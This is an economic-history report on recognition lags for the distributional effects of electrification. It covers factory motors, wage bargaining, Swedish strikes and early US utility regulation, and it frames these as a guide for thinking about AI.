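# How long it took to see the distributional conflicts in electrification, computers and the internet, and what that suggests for AI

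## General-purpose technologies and what counts as seeing a conflict

A general-purpose technology is one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Electricity, computers and the internet are the usual modern examples, and many economists now include artificial intelligence. These technologies make countries richer in the long run, but they also change who gets the money and who makes the decisions. For example, they can change what employers have to pay, what households owe for power, and whether governments can find out what companies are doing.

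According to a common account, people greeted electricity, computers and the internet as technical improvements and noticed only later that each had set some people against others. If the account is right, the past delays might give some idea of how long it will take to see what AI does to wages and to governments. But "noticed" could mean a worried letter, a legislative hearing, a statistic or a statute, and these can be decades apart, so testing the account requires dating each of them separately.

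### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea of a general-purpose technology in 1995 and gave it three properties. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, restate these as pervasiveness, improvement and innovation spawning. The technology should spread to most sectors, get better over time and so keep lowering its users' costs, and make new products and processes easier to invent.

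Long-run growth comes from the last property. Better computer chips make it easier to design better medical scanners, which add to the demand for chips and give chipmakers a reason to improve their chips again. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use this feedback between the industry that makes the technology and the industries that use it to distinguish a general-purpose technology from a merely useful one. But the distinction is a matter of degree because, as Jovanovic and Rousseau point out, most technologies have each property to some extent.

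Electricity spread more widely than computers. By 1929 nearly 70 percent of American households had electric service, and the typical manufacturing sector got almost as large a share of its horsepower from electricity. Computers spread less evenly across sectors, with computing equipment and software already making up more than 5 percent of the capital in a handful of sectors by 1975, while others bought very little until after 1985. Computers improved faster, however. Relative to consumer prices, the price of electricity fell by a factor of about 10 over the twentieth century, while the price of computing power fell by a factor of about 10,000 in the four decades after 1960. This comparison slightly understates electricity's improvement, because the price of a kilowatt-hour doesn't reflect better motors. American patents per person surged between 1900 and 1930 and again after 1977, which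 is consistent with both technologies leading to new inventions, though changes in patent law make patents an imperfect measure.

The internet is a harder case because it could be called a late stage of computing. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists digital technology and the internet as separate examples, but the better argument for separating them is that the internet did something distinct by making communication cheap. Agrawal and colleagues reexamined a survey of 86,879 American business establishments in 2000 and found that complex internal systems clustered in big cities, where the expertise was, while email and web browsing were slightly more common in smaller places, where a cheap link to the outside world was worth more. *The Internet as a general-purpose technology* (Clarke, Qiang and Xu, 2015) used data on firms around the world and found faster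 growth and higher productivity where firms used the internet more, in both high-tech and low-tech industries. There was no such robust pattern for fixed-line or mobile phones. Successful firms may buy better connections, so this doesn't prove that the internet caused the gains, but it does suggest that the internet offered firms something telephones didn't.

Agrawal and colleagues left open whether AI is a new general-purpose technology, an extension of information technology, one part of a broader technology of data science, or none of these. More recent work tends to support calling it a general-purpose technology. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a working paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found early signs of all three properties, as did *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026). Improvement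 is the easiest of the three to document, with the cost of training a model of a given size halving about every eight months through 2024. Estimates of spread vary widely depending on which firms are surveyed. A representative US Census Bureau survey put the share of firms using AI at about 17 percent in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey, whose sample leans toward large corporations, had reported 88 percent a few months earlier.

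### Conflicts over pay, work and authority

A distributional conflict is a dispute over who gains or loses income, ownership or authority because of a change. The interests can diverge well before anyone argues about them, which is why people can take time to see the conflict.

Bargaining power is the share of the gain from an employment relationship that a worker can secure, together with the alternatives that back the worker's demand. Even a skilled miner has little bargaining power in a town with one mine, because no other mine there can hire him.

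In conflicts over labor, economists look at task displacement, which happens when machines take over tasks that a group of workers used to do, and at the labor share, the part of national or industry income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. New technologies also create jobs, as they did for telephone operators and later for software designers, but these can be slow to arrive. Kishtainy (2025) recounts in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that in early industrial Britain, output per worker rose while real wages stagnated, and wages caught up only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Many of Manchester's hand-loom weavers worked 18-hour days as their pay collapsed.

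Governments and the companies that own a technology can also dispute who has authority over it. State capacity is a government's ability to raise revenue, gather information, employ expertise and enforce its decisions. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman) divides it slightly differently, into extracting revenue, coercing and administering. Governments can't create this capacity on demand. In the model from *The origins of state capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009), past investments in legal and fiscal capacity limit what a government can choose today. A city that employs no one able to read a power company's accounts will struggle to set a fair price for power, whatever its voters want.

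### A pay cut with no job lost

Layoffs are easy to see. A loss of bargaining power may not be, and a standard piece of labor economics explains why. Suppose a worker produces output worth y, and could get b from the best alternative to this job. Employer and worker are both better off together as long as y is larger than b. The difference, y − b, is the surplus they have to divide. If the worker's share of it is β, the wage is

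w = b + β(y − b).

If y = 50, b = 30 and β = 0.5, the surplus is 20 and the worker gets half of it on top of b, for a wage of 40. Suppose a technology then worsens the worker's alternatives, perhaps because other employers have automated the same task, and b falls to 20. The surplus grows to 30, but the wage falls to 20 + 15 = 35. The worker earns 5 less for the same job and the same output, so employment and productivity figures don't change.

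The same pay cut can happen in other ways. The worker's share β might fall, say because a union has collapsed. Or the employer might gain an alternative of its own, such as a machine that would earn it a profit of m without the worker. The wage falls even if the employer never buys the machine, because its availability shrinks the surplus to y − b − m.

| Case | y | b | β | m | Wage | Wage as share of output |
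|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 30 | 0.5 | 0 | 40 | 80% |
| Worker's alternative worsens | 50 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 35 | 70% |
| Worker's share of the surplus falls | 50 | 30 | 0.25 | 0 | 35 | 70% |
| Employer could use a machine | 50 | 30 | 0.5 | 10 | 35 | 70% |
| Alternative worsens while output rises | 60 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 40 | 67% |

In the last row, the technology raises the worker's output but worsens the worker's alternatives, and the wage stays at exactly 40. The worker has lost ground relative to the employer, but the pay slip would not show it. In the three middle rows, the wage falls from 40 to 35, and an economist who sees only the wage can't tell which of the three cases happened. This is attribution, the problem of showing that a technology, and not trade, policy or the business cycle, caused an observed change. For example, *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*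 (Stansbury and Summers, 2020) tied weaker worker power in the United States to lower wages and higher profit shares, but did not examine how much of the weakening came from automation.

The 0.5 is for easy arithmetic. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, by Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, puts β nearer 0.1, based on how little of a firm's extra productivity ends up in its workers' pay. That would make the worker's alternatives matter more, because with β at 0.1 the same drop in b cuts the wage by 9 instead of 5. But the formula did badly when they tested it on four Austrian reforms that raised unemployment benefits between 1976 and 2001. The standard version of the model predicted that wages would rise by 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefits, and the actual response was less than one cent. Reading b as an offer from another employer, rather than as life on benefits, only partly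 solves the problem, since the wages of people hired straight out of unemployment, who presumably had few rival offers, hardly responded either. The formula is more useful for keeping the possible causes apart than for calculating how much wages will change.

There is some direct evidence that machines employers could buy, but haven't, can affect wages. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024) builds the threat of automation into a model of the whole labor market, where it helps explain why American wages move so little compared with unemployment. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019), an unpublished manuscript, uses US survey data and finds lower wages in occupations that are easier to automate, even when employers haven't adopted the machines. The effect was stronger where unions were stronger. *Automation Threat and Labor Market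 Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) finds nearly the opposite union pattern in East Germany, where exposure to robots increased employers' power over routine workers in areas with weaker unions. Perhaps union members have more to lose in the US and are better protected in East Germany, but the research hasn't settled this.

Workers can also lose work and bargaining power at the same time. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that firms gain most from automating jobs that pay well above the workers' alternatives, so they automate those jobs first. They estimate that between 1980 and 2016 automation pushed American workers out of jobs that paid about 35 percent more than their alternatives, close to the gap between 40 and 30 in the example. In their model, the displaced workers all find other work, but it pays less.

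### Four milestones and three starting dates

With conflicts this easy to miss, "when did people see it?" needs a more exact form. The recognition lag is the time from a technology's first commercial use to a stated milestone in seeing its distributional effects. There are four milestones:

1. The first documented warning, meaning a dated text in which someone predicts or describes who will lose.
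2. The first official inquiry, when a public body investigates the matter.
3. The first widely accepted measurement, an estimate of the effect that most specialists are willing to argue from.
4. The first binding response in law, which somebody has to obey.

The other milestones require more agreement than a warning does, but the milestones need not come in this order. A legislature can act on anecdotes long before economists agree on a number. Each milestone also has its own weakness as evidence. With hindsight, one can find an early warning about almost anything, so a warning shows only that somebody could see the problem. Deciding what counts as "widely accepted" takes judgment. Legislators may pass a law for reasons that have little to do with the conflict it ends up settling.

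For electricity, this report counts from 1882, when Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York, the world's first large central power station, began selling current. For computers, it counts from 1951, when the first commercial machines reached customers in Britain and the United States. For the internet, it counts from about 1995, when the US government retired the publicly funded network backbone whose rules had restricted commercial traffic.

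These choices affect the measured lags. Jovanovic and Rousseau start each era only when electricity supplies 1 percent of horsepower, or computers make up 1 percent of capital, in the typical sector. Using their dates, 1894 and 1971, would shorten every lag for electricity by 12 years and every lag for computers by 20. First commercial use is a definite event, but counting from it includes years when hardly anyone owned the technology. Some of a long lag may therefore be time when there was little to see, a point that goes back to the economic historian Paul David's study of the dynamo. The internet's lags will look short next to electricity's, because the internet had already run on public money for about a quarter of a century before its start date, while the power industry began with a single station.

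### Three readings of the record

On the first reading, people saw the conflicts late. Engineers, investors and officials judged each technology by what it could do while the losses built up unnoticed, and the winners were entrenched by the time anyone investigated. If this reading is right, all four milestones, including the warning, should come long after first use.

People may instead have seen the conflicts early and then misread them or set them aside. In that case, someone described the problem within a few years, but the audience expected mass unemployment and stopped worrying when it didn't come, or prosperity made the problem seem less urgent. The long delay should then come between the warning and the later milestones.

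On the third reading, by contrast, alarm usually comes before harm and exceeds it. The economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth have traced predictions of ruin from machines since the Industrial Revolution, and the worst of them mostly did not come true. If this reading is right, warnings and even inquiries should come early and often, and later measurements should find less damage than the warnings predicted.

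## Why the effects came late: electric motors in factories

In 1899, seventeen years after the Pearl Street station opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. There were therefore few electrified factories in which to study how electricity affected workers. The usual explanation for the slow start is that a motor didn't change much until the owner had rebuilt the factory around it.

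### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or waterwheel drove all the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the system from engineers' reports of the time. The engine turned iron or steel "line shafts", usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected them to shorter shafts, and more belts connected those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The shafts and belts ran from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a room or the whole plant. Operators started a machine by working a clutch or shifting a belt from one pulley to another, and they usually had to oil the shafts and align the belts as well.

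The first electric motors changed almost none of this. Factories probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883, but the motors of that time usually had less than one horsepower. Stronger motors came on the market from 1885, and by the 1890s some manufacturers were replacing the engine with large motors that turned the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The power came by wire from a dam upriver, but the layout upstairs was the same, so weavers had no new skills to learn and managers had no new way to supervise the room.

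In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. Since a short shaft could point in any direction, an owner could group related operations in one department and run it while the rest of the plant stood idle. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with shops in six wings at right angles to the main building. Driving the machines in those wings with belts from a central shaft would have been very difficult. A department that did one kind of work and kept its own hours was also a natural unit to supervise, though there is much less evidence about supervision than about layout.

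The last step, "unit drive", put a motor on each machine and did away with the shafts. Factories could now arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. With the ceiling clear, overhead cranes could carry heavy pieces anywhere in the plant, and daylight reached places that belts had kept dark. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* adds that operators could change a machine's speed electrically instead of leaving their work to move a belt. It also quotes an engineer who observed in 1904 that industry was moving toward machines that did one specific job, day after day.

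It is hard to say whether these changes made factory work more or less skilled. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, argue that a separate motor gave each worker more room to specialize and use judgment. They also think employers began to value mature, reliable people who would stay, because a disruption did more damage in an electrified plant. But the same smooth flow of materials suited Henry Ford's assembly methods, which let managers speed up the work. Southern textile workers complained in the 1920s of the "stretch-out", in which mills pushed them to tend more machines. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, found more spindles per worker in North Carolina cotton mills after they electrified. That fits the complaint, but the mills could also have raised the ratio by employing fewer people to haul cotton.

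### Forty years to reach half

Paul David's 1990 study of the dynamo, which suggested why computers had not yet raised measured productivity, made the slow spread of factory motors famous. He pointed out that motors provided under 5 percent of factory drive in 1899 and only about half some forty years after the first central stations. In the table below, the first three shares are calculated from horsepower counts by Atack and Bateman in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, and the last two come from David and Wright.

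| Year | Years since Pearl Street | Electric motors' share of US factory power |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 17 | under 5% |
| 1904 | 22 | 12% |
| 1909 | 27 | 25% |
| 1919 | 37 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | 47 | nearly 80% |

Even these shares overstate how far the change had gone, because they include motors that turned old line shafts as well as motors that drove single machines. Group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its electric line shafts until 1962.

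Factory owners had a decent reason to wait to install electric motors. Energy was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a finished product, according to Devine, so even a large saving on coal hardly mattered. The financial benefit came mainly from extra output. Engineers in 1901 reported gains of 20 or 30 percent from the same floor space and number of workers, and the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power. But to get most of that gain, an owner had to rearrange the plant or build a new one, and it rarely paid to scrap a mill that still worked.

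Factory owners built new plants in the 1920s. Power had become cheaper after about 1914, as big regional utilities replaced small generators inside factories. For roughly three decades before the First World War, American manufacturing output had grown less than 1 percent a year faster than the labor and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5 percent a year faster. David and Wright found that this productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a cause that affected nearly every kind of factory.

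Electricity was not the only possible cause of the productivity surge. More than a million European immigrants a year had been arriving before 1914. The war and then new laws cut off the flow, and after 1920 real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Those wages gave employers a separate reason to reorganize work and keep good workers. David and Wright attribute the surge to a combination of two largely independent developments, one in power and one in labor. Damron cites estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing. A worker's raise in 1923 might have come from electric motors, the immigration laws or both, which makes it hard to attribute wage gains to either one.

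### Fast gains near the waterfalls

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) seriously challenges this story of slow rebuilding. It compares industries that used a lot of power with industries that used little, in American counties near hydroelectric plants and in counties farther away. If cheap electricity mattered, power-intensive industries should have pulled ahead mainly in the counties near the plants, and they quickly did. Being within 70 kilometers of a plant raised output per worker in a power-intensive industry by 4 percent relative to a less power-intensive one as early as 1900, and by about 11 percent by 1920.

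When the same researchers ignored location and compared only industries across the country, the gains didn't appear until 1930. The long national delay may therefore come from averaging a few places that had cheap power and moved fast with many that had no cheap power. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle was expensive or unavailable electricity, rather than the difficulty of reorganizing factories.

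Damron's factory records suggest that both obstacles were real. He used the North Carolina labor department's annual reports on individual factories, in a state where the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, so price and distance seem to explain which factories got electricity first. But mills that ran entirely on electricity outproduced the others by much more than mills that had added some motors and kept their steam or water power did. Established plants also gained less from electrifying than a comparison of all plants would suggest, so rebuilding helps explain how much factories benefited.

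The effects arrived at very different times in different places, so the recognition lag depended on where people looked. An investigator in the right mill town could have seen them in 1900, twenty or thirty years before they showed up in the national statistics.

### Strikes along a Swedish power line

The best evidence on electricity and bargaining power comes from Sweden, which had little coal, many large rivers, and one of the highest strike rates in the industrial world. In *More Power to the People*, Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021) asked whether strikes became more common where the power grid arrived. They followed 2,470 parishes, the smallest local districts in the records, through the first two decades of the twentieth century. The share of parishes connected to a grid rose from less than 5 percent in 1906 to more than 40 percent by 1916.

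Power companies might have run their lines to places that were already booming, and booming places have more strikes, so comparing connected and unconnected parishes would not be good evidence of whether electricity caused strikes. The researchers needed parishes that got electricity for reasons unrelated to their own economies. The Swedish state had built a large hydroelectric plant at Olidan in the west, which began supplying power in 1908, and another at Älvkarleby in the east, and it planned from early on to connect the two. Parishes that happened to lie between them got early access to the grid. The researchers compared the change in strikes after connection in 192 parishes along this route, the Western Line, with the change elsewhere.

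Before the line existed, these parishes had looked much like the rest of Sweden. They had slightly more strikes, 0.35 per parish against 0.25, but a gap of that size could easily be chance, and strikes were not already climbing faster there in the years just before connection. After connection:

- Strikes rose by about 11 percent.
- Strikes for higher wages, which the researchers call offensive, rose by almost 10 percent.
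- Strikes against wage cuts or layoffs, which they call defensive, rose by about 3 percent.
- The number of workers on strike rose by about 42 percent.

Many parishes had no strikes in a given period, so the researchers used the logarithm of one plus the number of strikes. The 11 percent figure therefore only approximates the rise in strikes. In a simpler test of whether a parish had any strikes, the chance rose by about 8 percentage points.

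In newly connected Swedish parishes, the extra strikes came in industry and services, where employment was growing, and in parishes that had been relatively industrial to begin with. The total labor force in connected parishes grew by about 11 percent. Strikes by farm workers showed no significant increase, although electric motors could take over threshing and other work that hired laborers had done by hand, and the share of people in agriculture fell by about 2.3 percentage points. If workers had been striking against the machines, one would expect the extra strikes among those who stood to lose their jobs.

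Molinder and colleagues therefore read the strikes as a sign of workers' strength. Workers whose skills are in demand can ask for more, while those whose jobs are about to disappear may have every reason to strike but little chance of winning. In the wage formula from the previous section, w = b + β(y − b), a growing local industry raises b, because someone who quits can find other work nearby. The strikers may also have been able to claim a larger β, their share of the surplus, because each idle day cost a firm more once it had paid for electric machinery, and replacements would have been hard to find in an industrial parish. Technology lowered wages through the same formula in the previous section's examples, but here it raises them.

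The interpretation is plausible but uncertain. When the researchers split the strikes by sector, the estimates for offensive and defensive strikes were too imprecise to tell apart. Farms may also have had little strike activity for another reason. Swedish farm laborers had no lasting national union until 1918, while about half of metalworkers had belonged to a union by around 1900, so displaced farmhands may have been angry but unable to organize. More strikes also don't show that workers won higher pay, because the study counts how often they walked out, not how often they succeeded. In 1909 Swedish unions lost a general strike so badly that many were weak for years afterward.

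Still, the result matters for the common account of late recognition, because hardly anyone at the time could have seen this as a conflict over electricity. The strikers asked for money, and the researchers could identify only two strikes in their records that might have aimed to block a new technology. *More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that of 2,336 strikes between 1916 and 1920, 66 percent were over wage increases and 7 percent were over wage cuts or layoffs. A newspaper reader would have correctly seen a wave of wage disputes. The part that electricity played appears only when someone compares the locations of the strikes with a map of the power lines.

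### Higher pay and a smaller share in American factories

American research has looked less at strikes and more at pay. In North Carolina factories outside textiles and furniture, Damron found that electrified plants paid about 16 percent more per worker than plants without electricity and produced over 30 percent more per worker, so their labor share was about 4 percent lower. Most workers would probably have accepted that. If a worker's output rises from 50 to 65 and the wage from 40 to 46, the worker is better off even though the worker's share falls from 80 to 71 percent.

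A lower labor share doesn't by itself show that workers had lost bargaining power. Electrified plants used more capital, and part of their income had to pay for it. Better-run plants may also have electrified sooner and paid higher wages. Damron followed 1,140 plants from 1915 to 1920, which removes fixed differences of that kind. Wages and output still rose with electrification, but by less, and the fall in the labor share was no longer statistically significant.

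The raises did not go to everyone. North Carolina's cotton mills reported the highest and lowest daily wages they paid to men and to women. After a mill electrified, its best-paid men earned about 4.5 percent more and its best-paid women about 3.5 percent more, but the lowest wages didn't change. Damron takes this as a sign that electricity favored skilled workers and replaced some unskilled ones, especially those who carried materials. The pattern was the same for both sexes, so the increase in top wages probably didn't come only from hiring a few well-paid electricians.

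Studies of occupations reach different conclusions. Gray (2013), in *Taking technology to task*, identified the tasks involved in each American factory occupation and found that electrification "hollowed out" the middle. Demand rose for clerical, numerical, planning and people skills compared with manual ones, and fell for the jobs in the middle that depended on dexterity. Fiszbein and colleagues likewise found fewer craftsmen and more low-skilled production workers where cheap power reached industries that used a lot of it. In Sweden, however, medium-skilled jobs grew.

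These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Swedish figures cover the whole economy, including farmhands who moved into better jobs, whereas the American studies of occupations cover only manufacturing. Gaggl, Gray and colleagues studied whole American counties and found a shift similar to the Swedish one: between 1910 and 1940, the average expansion of high-voltage lines raised the share of machine operatives by 3.3 percentage points and lowered the share of farmers by 2.1. Damron measured pay inside a mill without knowing what jobs people did, and a mill could employ fewer craftsmen and still pay its best workers more than before. Researchers have not agreed on whether electricity was good for skilled workers, and there may be no single answer.

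Firm size also mattered. Fiszbein and colleagues found that cheap electricity raised output and employment where firms were small. Where firms were large, output per worker rose but employment hardly grew. Their explanation is that a large firm with few competitors can keep the savings as profit, while small competing firms have to cut prices and sell more. They lacked data on prices, so they used firm size as a stand-in for market power. If they are right, the same motor could be good or bad for local workers depending on how much competition the factory faced.

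They also estimated that electrification reduced the labor share, although the effect was statistically significant only for 1920. Meanwhile, the national labor share was rising. A statistician who watched the national figure would have concluded that workers were gaining relative to owners, and would have had no reason to suspect that electrification was reducing workers' share.

### The argument over technological unemployment

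Americans argued about machines and workers during electrification, but mostly about jobs. The phrase "technological unemployment" came into wide use around 1928, when productivity was climbing fast but factory employment was not. A Senate committee held hearings on unemployment that winter. The economist Isador Lubin, who advised it, tracked down several hundred laid-off workers and found that many were still out of work months later. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes called technological unemployment a new disease, though he expected it to be temporary.

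Optimists argued that machines made goods cheaper, so people would buy more of them or spend the savings on something else, and this spending would create new jobs. Pessimists replied that the new jobs might come too slowly, or in the wrong places, or not at all if people had no money to spend. The Depression then put millions out of work for reasons that had little to do with machines, which made it nearly impossible to tell who was right. The federal government set up a National Research Project in 1935 to study new industrial techniques and the prospects for re-employment, and a joint committee of Congress and federal agencies held hearings on technology in 1940. That January, President Roosevelt told Congress that the country still had not found a way to employ the labor its efficient industries no longer needed. Wartime hiring soon ended the debate, though neither side had been shown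 to be right.

Later research partly supports both sides. The economist Miguel Morin studied the American concrete industry during the Depression. Concrete is a useful test case because producers sell locally and can't easily move to where power is cheap. Cheaper electricity led them to use more electrical equipment and fewer workers, with no effect on output, and the effects were stronger in counties where the Depression was more severe. This is close to what the pessimists feared, but it covers only one industry during the Depression, and the broader studies of factories and counties do not show electricity reducing employment overall.

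Telephone operators are the clearest case of a real loss that didn't appear in the totals. Operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for young American women, and operators once made up more than half of the workforce at the telephone company AT&T. Between 1920 and 1940, the company replaced them with mechanical switches in over half of the country's telephone network. Because cities automated in different years, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare young women in cities that had just automated with those in cities that hadn't yet.

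Most of the operators' jobs disappeared, but the next generation of young women was just as likely to have work, because clerical and service jobs grew enough to replace the lost ones. A decade later, however, the women who had already been operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or no longer working. An official in 1935 who looked at employment among young women in these cities would have found nothing wrong. To find the harm, Feigenbaum and Gross had to use genealogical records to trace individual women from one census to the next.

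AT&T was also slow to adopt mechanical switching. Inventors had developed it in the 1880s, but the company began adopting it only in the late 1910s and took decades more to finish (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*).

The interwar debate counts as a warning and, from 1928, as an official inquiry, 46 years after Pearl Street, though it was about machinery in general and focused on the number of jobs. It was also partly mistaken about who was losing. Harry Jerome's *Mechanization in Industry* (1934), the major American survey of the subject, emphasized savings on unskilled labor such as handling materials. But Fiszbein and colleagues find that in factories with cheap power, the unskilled share of the workforce grew and the craftsmen's share fell.

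### A measurement a century later

Careful estimates of what electricity did to workers' pay, skills and bargaining power are almost all recent. In 1998, 116 years after the Pearl Street station opened, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz published their influential argument that electrification raised the demand for skilled labor. Gray's study followed in 2013, and the Swedish strike study appeared in 2021, 113 years after Olidan began supplying power.

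Lost records account for some of the delay. The original factory returns from the US Census of Manufactures for these decades no longer exist, so Damron had to build his dataset from the reports of one state's labor department. Economists also needed computers, digitized censuses and better methods for separating cause from coincidence. But in Sweden the main data had existed since the 1910s. Officials had recorded where each strike happened and what the strikers wanted, and surveyors had mapped the power lines in 1906, 1911 and 1916. Historians knew that strikes and electricity had spread through the country in the same years but, according to Molinder and colleagues, had rarely connected the two.

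## From city disputes to federal law: control of electric power companies

Economists took a century to measure what electricity did to factory workers, but customers could see the price of electricity on their bills. Within a few years of Pearl Street's opening, Americans were arguing over who should own the power companies and what they could charge. But Congress didn't pass a law to control the groups that owned most of these companies until 1935, 53 years after Pearl Street opened.

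### City plants and the first state board

An electric company had to run its wires along public streets, so it needed a franchise, a contract with the city that let it use the streets. Companies bribed city councilors to get franchises, and councilors could demand money by threatening to let in a competitor. Some reformers concluded that the city should generate the power itself.

Four American municipalities set up their own electric systems in 1882, the year Pearl Street opened. Bradley (1996), in *The Origins of Political Electricity*, counts more than 100 of them by 1890, 728 by 1900 and 1,534 by 1910. Most were in small towns, and even near their peak in 1922 they served only 13 percent of the population. Some towns built plants to get street lights that nobody else was offering, rather than to protest against a private company.

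Warnings also appeared in books. In 1888 the economist Richard Ely argued for municipal ownership. A year later, in *Monopolies and the People*, Charles Baker called it folly to let rival companies string duplicate wires. He wanted one company per district, with something other than competition to control its prices. The first documented warning about who would pay for electricity therefore came within seven years of its first commercial use.

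By then Massachusetts had set up a state board to regulate gas companies, in 1885, and had extended its authority to electric companies in 1887, five years after the Pearl Street station opened. Historians disagree about how much power the board had. Bradley, following a survey from the 1930s, classes it as a strong commission, while McGuire and Granovetter (1999), in *Using Public Policy-Making to Lock-In an Industry Structure*, describe it as advisory.

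Massachusetts probably moved so quickly because of earlier experience with gas. Gas companies had been bargaining with American cities over streets and lighting contracts since 1816, so legislators had already seen this conflict and could add electricity to the existing gas board's responsibilities. Still, no other state created a comparable commission for electricity until New York did in 1905.

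### Ontario and Cleveland

In Ontario, the power companies took the dispute beyond the cities. Their trade group, the Canadian Electrical Association, began a campaign against municipal ownership in June 1897. *Private Electrical Utilities and Municipal Ownership in Ontario, 1891-1900* (Dewar, 1983) describes how the association's president, John Yule, accepted that a town could go into the electricity business. He feared that a town would use tax money to compete with a company that paid those taxes. Two years later, the province passed the "Conmee Clauses", which required a town to buy out the local electric or gas company before starting its own service.

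The companies also knew how to exploit a weak council. At the association's 1898 convention, A.A. Wright advised his colleagues to have their street-lighting contracts end on March 1, and to slip in a clause renewing them for a year unless one side gave thirty days' notice. Ontario towns held elections at the start of the year. The old council, hoping for the company's help in the election, would have "forgotten" to give notice, and the new council usually didn't meet until the end of January. By the time the March bill arrived, the new councilors had missed the deadline to cancel.

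The Conmee Clauses protected the companies for only a few years. They also helped move the argument to the provincial government, which had more money and authority than a town council. In 1906 Ontario created the Hydro-Electric Power Commission, a public body whose slogan was "service at cost." American reformers cited the commission for decades.

Cleveland took longer and achieved much less. Louis Tuckerman, a populist doctor, called for a city light plant in 1890. Tom Johnson, a former utility owner who became mayor in 1901, told crowds that the city should own its monopolies because "if you do not own them they in turn will own you". His main fight was over streetcars, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Municipal Ownership*, but in 1903 he also proposed a city power plant. A committee of the Chamber of Commerce replied that "regulation not ownership is the safe policy for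 the city".

The plant opened in 1914, 24 years after Tuckerman first asked for it and five years after Johnson lost office. Clevelanders already saw the conflict, and they spent those 24 years fighting elections, clearing legal obstacles and arguing over whether a city could run a power plant without staffing it with politicians' friends.

### Why the companies asked for regulation

Samuel Insull, the head of Chicago Edison, had proposed state regulation in an 1898 speech to the National Electric Light Association (NELA), the American industry's trade group. Under his plan, each company would get the exclusive right to serve a territory, and a public body would fix its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. He argued that two sets of generators and wires cost more than one, and that investors charged high interest to a company that a new rival could ruin.

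Most of Insull's fellow executives preferred to keep dealing with city councils. The spread of municipal plants changed their minds, and in 1907 a NELA committee he led warned that private companies had to accept regulation or risk public ownership.

The National Civic Federation, a private organization with members from business, labor and universities, was meanwhile studying public and private ownership. Its report, also published in 1907, recommended legal monopolies under public supervision. McGuire and Granovetter searched the participants' papers and concluded that utility leaders had used their personal connections and control of resources to steer the study, which was meant to be impartial, toward the system they wanted. That system disadvantaged city-owned plants and private firms that sold electricity as a sideline.

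The economist John Commons, who had worked with Insull on the study, drafted Wisconsin's 1907 law, and other states copied it. By 1915 there were 33 commissions with authority over electricity, including the District of Columbia's.

Bradley, an advocate of deregulation, takes this history as evidence that regulation served the utilities. Chicago's price halved between 1892 and 1897, while companies competed there, and the average national price fell from 3.36 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902 to 2.48 cents in 1912. The economist Gregg Jarrell found that in 1912, companies in the states that regulated early charged 46 percent less than companies in the states that regulated later. If states had wanted to protect customers from monopolies, those with the highest prices should have acted first. Prices then fell more slowly in the early group, as one would expect if the commissions were protecting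 companies from competition.

The main reply is that power stations need investors. A company can't move a station once it is built, so a city could demand bribes or hold the price down to little more than the running cost, and the company would still lose less by staying open than by closing. Investors who expected this would not build. The economist John Neufeld therefore sees state regulation as potentially benefiting both sides by ending city corruption, according to *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, a post about his research on the blog Knowledge Problem. Knittel (2006), in *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation*, found that states with shortages of generating capacity and few electrified homes adopted regulation sooner. This suggests that legislators were partly responding to customers who wanted more electricity, though states with a lot of industry or coal mining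 also adopted it early.

Both sides expect regulation to raise prices, so prices can't settle the argument, but they disagree about investment. If regulation made investors feel safe, companies should have built more generators, but if it protected a monopoly, they should have sold less electricity at a higher price and needed fewer. In *Capture or contract?*, Lyon and Wilson (2012) tested this with census data from 1902 to 1937 and found that private companies expanded more slowly under state regulation. One of their estimates implies that the average regulated state would have had 75 percent more private generating capacity in 1937 without regulation.

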